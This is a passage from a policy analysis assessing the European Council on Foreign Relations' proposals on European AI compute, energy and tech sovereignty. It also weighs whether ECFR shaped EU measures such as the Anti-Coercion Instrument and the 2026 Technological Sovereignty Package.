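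The result depends heavily on how fast world compute grows, which Verdi does not estimate. If it tripled every year, Europe would need about 68 times as much computing power in 2030 as in 2027.

The 2% starting point is itself doubtful. It combines French data centre plans with the EU's "AI gigafactories", large sites for training and running models. According to *Europe's AI Revolution Runs on Public Infrastructure* (Kapoor, 2026), the EU opened its call for up to seven of these only in July 2026, so they are unlikely to be running at full scale in 2027. The EU also has 19 smaller "AI Factories" attached to its supercomputers. Total European investment in these smaller sites and in supercomputing should reach €10 billion over the seven years to 2027. Planned investment in the American Stargate project alone is about $500 billion.

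A share of world compute is also an odd way to measure "just enough". If American companies double their spending, Europe's share falls, but its hospitals and ministries need no more computing power. A better target would be the capacity needed to keep essential services running through a cut-off. Verdi says Europeans need not own all of the infrastructure, but an American-owned data centre in Frankfurt would count towards Europe's share and still be exposed to orders from Washington. Even European-owned data centres would mostly use American chips, and in Verdi's scenario Washington stops their delivery.

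### Powering the data centres

All of this needs electricity. In *Fast energy*, a 2026 ECFR brief, Nicu Popescu and Alan Riley argue that electricity is the main constraint on AI. China added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, while the United States added about 50. In Europe, new wind and solar plants can wait more than five years for permits, and wholesale gas in 2025 cost three to five times as much as in the United States.

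Popescu and Riley want the EU to treat the energy shortage almost as an emergency. The EU would use the legal powers it invoked to speed up renewable projects during the 2022 energy crisis, and a small group of national and Commission representatives would clear obstacles. They want it to use every available technology, including nuclear power, batteries and gas. To lower costs, they favour gas contracts of 15 to 20 years, a review of carbon pricing, and nuclear plants that technology companies help finance.

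Some of this could help quickly, such as home batteries paired with solar panels, which need no new grid connection. But much of it would take years. Gas turbines take three to four years to arrive, and Popescu and Riley expect no small modular reactors in the EU until the 2030s.

Their gas proposal also conflicts with ECFR's work on technology. They accept that Europe would buy more American gas, but consider the risk tolerable because American exporters have a strong incentive to keep selling and because Canada, Mexico and others will sell too. Verdi rejects the first argument when cloud companies make it, arguing that a determined administration can overrule them. The second argument is stronger, because Europe can replace American gas with Canadian gas far more easily than it can replace Amazon's cloud with a European one.

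The new power stations could also end up supplying the hyperscalers that Europe is trying to rely on less. Kapoor describes a planned German data centre that will use as much electricity as 600,000 households and employ around 120 people. Kapoor wants developers to help pay for the grid and add renewable generation. Without such conditions, Europe could use up political support to provide the hyperscalers with cheap power.

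### Should Europe build its own AI at all?

Bruegel's *Europe’s artificial intelligence strategy should be built on European strengths* (2026) argues for adopting the best AI available, wherever it comes from. It holds that a lead in AI models is temporary, because competitors copy them quickly, and that Europe would gain more by fitting AI into its industries. It would judge developers by whether they obey European law, and it argues that a "buy European" rule would weaken competition without guaranteeing good behaviour.

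In 2024 Torreblanca and Verdi answered an earlier form of this argument by saying that Europe was behind in adoption too. On current trends, they wrote, only 20% of European businesses would use AI by 2030, against an EU target of 75%. But slow adoption is a reason to do what Bruegel recommends. The June 2026 cut-off gives ECFR a much better reply, because European laws on how suppliers behave can't make Washington let them supply Europe.

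Bruegel does accept that Europe needs enough computing and cloud capacity to keep its economy viable during a disruption, and it favours open-source AI, so the two sides are closer than their titles suggest. They disagree about how much capacity to build and whether governments should favour European sellers. Verdi has the better argument for sensitive public services, but Bruegel's warning about cost and competition is more convincing for the rest of the economy.

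The competition economist Cristina Caffarra (2026) attacks the adoption strategy from the opposite direction in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*. She objects to the idea that Europe should concede almost anything for access to American frontier models, including energy and permitting favours for hyperscalers, and considers it dangerous to let those models into Europe's factories on such terms. This is a problem for ECFR's hopes of using manufacturing as leverage, since Europe has less to bargain with if its factories can't run without American models.

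Another objection is that building European companies may not make Europe independent. Kaltheuner and Saari (2026) argue in *How Europe Can Escape a Captured AI Ecosystem* that value from successful European AI firms tends to flow to American laboratories and then to hyperscalers. They point out that Nvidia has bought Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open models, and that the German translation company DeepL has partnered with Amazon's cloud business. They argue that more venture capital and publicly funded data centres don't change these incentives.

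Verdi had warned that a shortage of compute could lead to American takeovers of European champions, and his rules on cloud competition and public purchasing would keep some of the money in Europe. His venture capital proposals are more exposed to the criticism, because investors in start-ups usually want to sell them eventually, and the richest buyers are often American. Public money for open-source models has a similar weakness, because anyone can use the models, including the hyperscalers, which can run them more cheaply than most.

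It is also unclear which layer will be worth owning. In *Who Wins AI?*, Gahntz (2026) describes four possible markets, depending on whether models become interchangeable and how much capital it takes to compete. If good models become cheap to build and run, a European push for 10% of world compute could be wasteful. If models become interchangeable but remain expensive to produce, compute would be the layer to own. Verdi's plan would be safer if the EU reviewed the 10% target as the market developed.

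### Retaliation, and a more selective sovereignty

Verdi expects Washington to object. He suggests that Europeans avoid mentioning dependence on America, or even the EuroStack, when they adopt these measures, although his own brief is subtitled "A European plan to escape American technology". He also proposes concessions, such as helping the United States keep its lead in cutting-edge chips and AI compute. He cites the precedent of Galileo, the European satellite navigation system, which the EU completed after making concessions to Washington.

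Galileo shows that a European project can survive American opposition. It is a less reliable guide to cloud computing, where European purchasing rules would take revenue directly from some of America's largest companies. The proposed concession is also a large one, because Europe is most exposed in advanced chips and compute. The narrow scope of Verdi's proposal is probably its strongest protection against retaliation, because reserving defence and government contracts for European suppliers gives Washington less to fight over than a general preference for them would.

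Anu Bradford, the Columbia law professor known for her work on how EU rules spread abroad, takes a similar position. Her *Pour une souveraineté technologique sélective* (2026) calls for a third way between the illusion of total technological sovereignty and resignation to vassalage. *How Technology Is Reshaping the World Order* (2026) argues that Europe has strong leverage but must be ready to use it, with the aim of creating a new kind of international cooperation. Verdi's "just enough" is a form of selective sovereignty, with more emphasis on what Europe should build for itself. His doubts about retaliation also make him less confident than Bradford that Europe can use its leverage before it has built more. Torreblanca and Verdi consulted Bradford for their 2024 brief, so her agreement is weaker support for ECFR's approach than agreement from someone they hadn't consulted.

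## Has ECFR changed what the EU thinks and does?

Agreement between an ECFR paper and an EU law is weak evidence that ECFR influenced the law, because many organisations in Brussels recommend similar things at the same time, and some of their papers repeat what officials have already told them in private. Better evidence would be work commissioned by an EU institution, a citation in an official text, a proposal that ECFR made first and the EU then adopted, or an official who credits ECFR with changing a decision. No official appears to have publicly given ECFR such credit on technology policy, so the case for its influence has to rest on documents.

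### A study for the European Parliament

The clearest documented link between ECFR and EU institutions starts with a study that the European Parliament's special committee on AI commissioned from ECFR's Ulrike Franke. In *Artificial Intelligence diplomacy*, Franke (2021) described six ways AI might change the balance of power: rivalry between the United States and China, authoritarian control, "AI nationalism", the growing power of private companies, military uses, and artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. On artificial general intelligence, she advised Europe to invest in AI safety, which ECFR's later technology papers mostly leave out.

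Her first recommendation was a European Security Commission on AI, with members from national governments, business and civil society. She adapted the idea from the American commission on AI and national security, whose report she cited often because Europeans had published so little of their own. She argued that without such work, Europe would adopt American priorities, which put China far ahead of Russia. She also wanted Europe to set up a research centre on the subject, work closely with Washington and keep its focus on trustworthy AI, and she wanted member states to publish military AI strategies.

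Five months later the committee's rapporteur, the German conservative Axel Voss, posted a long draft of its report on his website. The draft (European Parliament, 2021) proposed a "European Security Commission on AI" with the same three groups of members. The commission would "analyse the impact of AI on European security" and develop recommendations, which is almost exactly Franke's wording. The passage doesn't credit her, but the similarity is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

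The proposal was not adopted. A shorter official draft (European Parliament, 2022) left it out, along with many other recommendations, to meet a length limit. Voss promised to bring the missing paragraphs back as amendments. The final text, the European Parliament's *Report on artificial intelligence in a digital age* (2022), still recommends that the EU analyse AI's impact on European security, "in cooperation with" governments, companies, researchers and civil society, but does not propose a new body to do it. Voss's plan for an EU Cyber Defence Agency was similarly reduced to a suggestion to strengthen the existing European Defence Agency. Franke's idea probably failed because MEPs were wary of new institutions in general.

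The final report lists her study by title, as one of eleven from the same parliamentary department. The report's passages on military AI include no call for member states to publish strategies. It endorses trustworthy AI and cooperation with the United States, but both were EU policy before she wrote the study.

Her larger complaint, which she and Torreblanca repeated a month later, was that Europeans ignored AI's effect on power. The report does better on this than the national strategies she criticised, warning that new technologies could affect the geopolitical standing of whole countries and that hostile states could use AI to "weaponise interdependence". But the committee had produced its own working paper on AI and external policy in March 2021, three months before her study, so it didn't need ECFR to raise the subject. Parliament adopted the text as a non-binding resolution in May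 2022, by 495 votes to 34 according to its 2022 summary of the vote.

### The law against economic coercion

The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument looks like a bigger success. This law, in force since December 2023, allows the EU to retaliate against economic coercion by other states. ECFR had proposed something very similar in 2020, when its series of papers *Defending Europe's Economic Sovereignty* called for a "collective defence instrument" and an EU Resilience Office to monitor coercion and coordinate the response.

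The order of events weakens ECFR's claim to the idea. EPRS (2022), the Parliament's research service, recounts that MEPs and several governments raised the problem in 2020 while amending the EU's trade enforcement rules. They did so partly because the US had threatened tariffs over France's tax on digital services. The Commission president announced an initiative on 16 September 2020, and ECFR's series most likely came out a few weeks later. The three main EU institutions then agreed that the Commission would propose a law by the end of 2021. The Commission published a first assessment in February 2021, according to its proposal (European Commission, 2021).

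ECFR's task force on coercion worked in the same months, under Jonathan Hackenbroich, then an ECFR policy fellow. In *Measured response*, Hackenbroich and Zerka (2021) acknowledge that the Commission was already designing the instrument. So ECFR was too late to put the law on the agenda, but it still had time to influence the design.

The hardest design question was which kinds of pressure should allow the EU to retaliate. A narrow law would cover only attempts to override a government's decisions, such as a punitive tariff. It would miss much of the pressure on companies, including China's "popular boycotts", in which brands such as H&M disappeared from Chinese shopping apps after the EU imposed human rights sanctions. A broad law would cover these cases but would be harder to justify legally and easier for protectionists to abuse. Hackenbroich and Zerka recommended what they called option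 1.5, a narrow law with a mechanism for adding other serious cases if governments agreed.

The EU chose a single definition, with no separate mechanism for adding cases. The law applies when a state uses or threatens measures affecting trade or investment to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a particular act. This covers disguised and informal methods, but not pressure that aims only to change a company's behaviour.

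ECFR's advice on retaliation fits the law better. Hackenbroich and Zerka wanted a long list of possible measures, including tariffs, limits on investment, exclusion from public contracts and export controls. They also wanted a procedure that didn't require unanimity. The law has a long list of measures, and a qualified majority of governments can approve its use. But EU trade policy already worked largely by qualified majority, so Commission lawyers would probably have started with that procedure without ECFR's advice.

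The Resilience Office is the idea that can most confidently be traced to ECFR, and the EU turned it down, as it did Franke's security commission. The Commission considered an office of that name and rejected it at an early stage, so someone there had evidently taken ECFR's idea seriously enough to examine it. Hackenbroich was still calling for the office in *Tough trade* in February 2022.

The task force's membership makes influence harder to trace. It included senior people from the Czech, Dutch, French, German, Spanish and Swedish governments, as well as from business. An official could have taken ECFR's ideas back to a ministry, or brought the ministry's ideas to ECFR, which then published them. Hackenbroich and Zerka say that they took participants' views into account, though the paper was not a consensus. Agreement between the French finance ministry and an ECFR paper in June 2021 would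 therefore not show who had persuaded whom.

The law has since had at least one serious test, in the dispute over Greenland. Ruehling argues in a paper for the Berlin think tank GPPi that Europe's threat to use it showed that Trump responds to pressure. Hackenbroich and Zerka had wanted an instrument that would work mainly by deterrence, so this counts in favour of their reasoning, whether or not they deserve credit for the law.

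### Jobs, meetings and polls

Hackenbroich later joined the Commission department responsible for the instrument, where his World Economic Forum profile, *Jonathan Hackenbroich*, lists him as a policy officer for trade strategy. His move shows that the Commission valued his knowledge, and he may have helped put the law into practice, but neither explains why the law exists. Nicu Popescu, who co-wrote ECFR's energy brief, has also worked in government, as Moldova's foreign minister from 2021 to 2024.

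ECFR also has access to senior officials. Before the Commission published its proposal, Hackenbroich discussed it with Sabine Weyand, the Commission's director-general for trade, in ECFR's webinar *Anti-Coercion Instrument*. In 2026 ECFR is co-chairing Think7, but the G7 governments can ignore the group's proposals, and no G7 decision on AI can be traced to ECFR's role. Such access is necessary for influence but far from proof of it. Zerka and Kobzova, in slides about their poll, describe ECFR's offices as a way to "understand and influence the debate in key national capitals", though the understanding is easier to demonstrate than the influence.

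Polling is another way ECFR can influence politicians, because it shows them what voters will accept. For *Home Alone*, ECFR polled people in 13 EU countries, Switzerland and the United Kingdom in May 2026. Only 11% of respondents called the United States an ally, down from 16% six months earlier and 22% in November 2024. Half saw it as a "necessary partner", and a quarter as a rival or an adversary. In every country, most respondents doubted that the United States would help if their country were attacked.

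Zerka and Kobzova conclude that voters have given leaders political room to pursue European autonomy and that leaders are failing to use it. They have a fair case on defence. Most publics favour higher military spending and buying European weapons, although Germans and Italians are closely divided on buying European weapons. Most supporters of the governing parties in Austria, Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden also back joint borrowing to pay for defence, even though these countries have traditionally resisted the idea.

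But support falls when the question includes a cost. More people opposed than supported putting defence ahead of other public spending, with majorities against in Germany, Italy and Spain. Europeans also don't want a complete break with America. Most expect relations to improve after Trump, and only 29% would replace NATO with a European organisation; 28% oppose this and the rest have no firm view.

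The published results don't cover AI, cloud computing or chips. A minister who wants to move hospital records off an American cloud can't learn from them whether patients would accept a worse service or a higher bill. People may well want European software for the same reasons they want European missiles, but they use software every day and would notice if it got worse.

The poll reached a wide audience, and DW's *Only 1 in 10 Europeans see US as an ally* (2026) led with its most striking number. But *Europe's Call for Greater Independence* (Kommer, Bohrn and Schmidt, 2026) had already documented this mood in May, reporting that nearly three in four people in the EU wanted it to "go its own way" after decades of close cooperation with the United States. The poll also could not have prompted the Commission's main proposals on tech sovereignty, which the Commission had presented a week before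 ECFR published the results on 10 June.

### Did the EuroStack brief shape the June 2026 package?

On 3 June 2026 the European Commission presented its European Technological Sovereignty Package. It consists of two proposed laws (the Chips Act 2.0 and the Cloud and AI Development Act), a strategy for open-source software and a roadmap for AI in the energy system (European Commission, *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience*, 2026). The package overlaps a good deal with the EuroStack brief that Giorgos Verdi had published about half a year earlier.

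The cloud law would create four EU-wide levels of assurance for cloud services and require each government to assess its sovereignty risks. It also aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. The chips law would limit permitting to 12 months, help European chipmakers find industrial buyers, and aim for €120 billion of investment by 2035. These details come from Mondaq's legal summary, *EU proposes tech sovereignty package with major implications for digital markets*.

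Most of this was under way before Verdi's brief appeared. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, called for a cloud and AI law in his September 2024 report on European competitiveness. Within days, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen included such a law in her instructions to Henna Virkkunen, the incoming technology commissioner. In April 2025 the Commission announced the data-centre target that it went on to propose in 2026.

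| Verdi's request | Who had asked for it earlier | What the Commission did before or around the time of the brief | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| European providers for sensitive public work | Draghi; France, in talks on EU cloud certification | Graded bidders on sovereignty in an October 2025 tender for its own cloud services | Assurance levels and national risk assessments, proposed June 2026 |
| Preference for European suppliers in public purchasing | France; about 100 firms and groups in a EuroStack letter of March 2025 | Promised a preference in strategic sectors in July 2024 | The assurance levels could favour European firms, depending on how governments apply them |
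| A second Chips Act | All 27 member states, in September 2025 | Had announced that it would propose one | Proposed June 2026 |
| Cloud companies under the Digital Markets Act | The law's own drafters, who included cloud computing in its scope in 2022 | Opened investigations into Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services on 18 November 2025 | The Commission aimed to finish within about a year |

The Digital Markets Act, in the last row, imposes extra duties on very large platforms to keep markets open. Amazon and Microsoft had avoided these duties in cloud computing because the law's automatic thresholds count users, which suits social networks better than business services. The Commission can still apply the duties to a company after an investigation. These take months to prepare, so officials must have been working on this one well before Verdi's brief could have reached them.

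Verdi wanted Europe to make more mainstream chips, while the Commission's package also proposed "Grand Challenges" for AI chips. He measured success by Europe's share of the world's compute, and the Commission by the growth of Europe's own capacity. If officials had worked from his brief, some of its more unusual features would probably have appeared in the package. Draghi, the French government and the EuroStack campaigners had also asked for most of what the brief and the package share. Verdi openly acknowledges his debt to the campaigners, so he may have helped to spread their ideas without originating them.

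He still had time to affect the details. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) notes that the Commission postponed the package several times, and officials could have revised their drafts in the months after his brief came out. To show that they did, someone would need to compare drafts from before and after the brief, or find the brief in the Commission's files.

The package also falls well short of what Verdi wants. Parliament debated it on 16 June, according to AK Europa's *Europe advances digital sovereignty*, but turning proposals like these into law usually takes more than a year. Open Future points out that the headline sums are mostly targets for investment the Commission hopes to attract. They include €200 billion for data centres by 2036 and another €100 billion for cloud computing, AI and gigafactories. The open-source strategy, which covers one of Verdi's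 priorities, has €2 billion over seven years.

### Other explanations

American conduct explains more of Europe's change of mind than any think tank could. The share of Europeans who see the United States as an ally halved in eighteen months, during which Trump threatened to annex Greenland, announced troop withdrawals from Europe and put pressure on Kyiv. Those events were enough to make a commissioner worry about American cloud services without reading a policy brief. The June cut-off of Anthropic's models can't have caused the package, which came nine days earlier, but it gave supporters a much better argument for passing it.

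ECFR wasn't the only source of warnings. The "Europe 2031" scenario was widely read and made the danger vivid to many people who don't read foreign policy papers. An official who came to fear a cut-off in 2026 could have got the idea from that scenario, from Verdi's or from the news.

ECFR did not invent the vocabulary of tech sovereignty. Von der Leyen promised "technological sovereignty" in some critical areas in July 2019, a year before ECFR published a collection of essays on Europe's digital sovereignty. Franke later wrote in her study for Parliament that discussions of the subject "abound". Both ECFR and the French government helped to keep the term in use and gave it a harder, more geopolitical meaning.

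Donald Abelson argues in *Do Think Tanks Matter?* (2002) that think tanks' influence is very hard to measure, because many people contribute to a policy and think tanks have an incentive to exaggerate their part. John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) is more useful for assessing ECFR. Kingdon found that experts develop solutions long before anyone wants them, and that governments adopt one when a problem becomes urgent and the politics allow it. On this account, a think tank matters if its proposal is ready and familiar by then. ECFR's work on coercion fits this description reasonably well. The EuroStack brief fits it less well, because the Commission had already chosen its solutions. No published study appears to isolate ECFR's effect on EU digital policy.

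The negotiations on the two laws may be a clearer test of ECFR's influence than anything so far. Many groups want quotas for European cloud providers, so ECFR will have to share the credit if MEPs add them. But the target of 5% of world compute seems to be Verdi's own, so ECFR will have a good claim to credit if that target appears in the final text.
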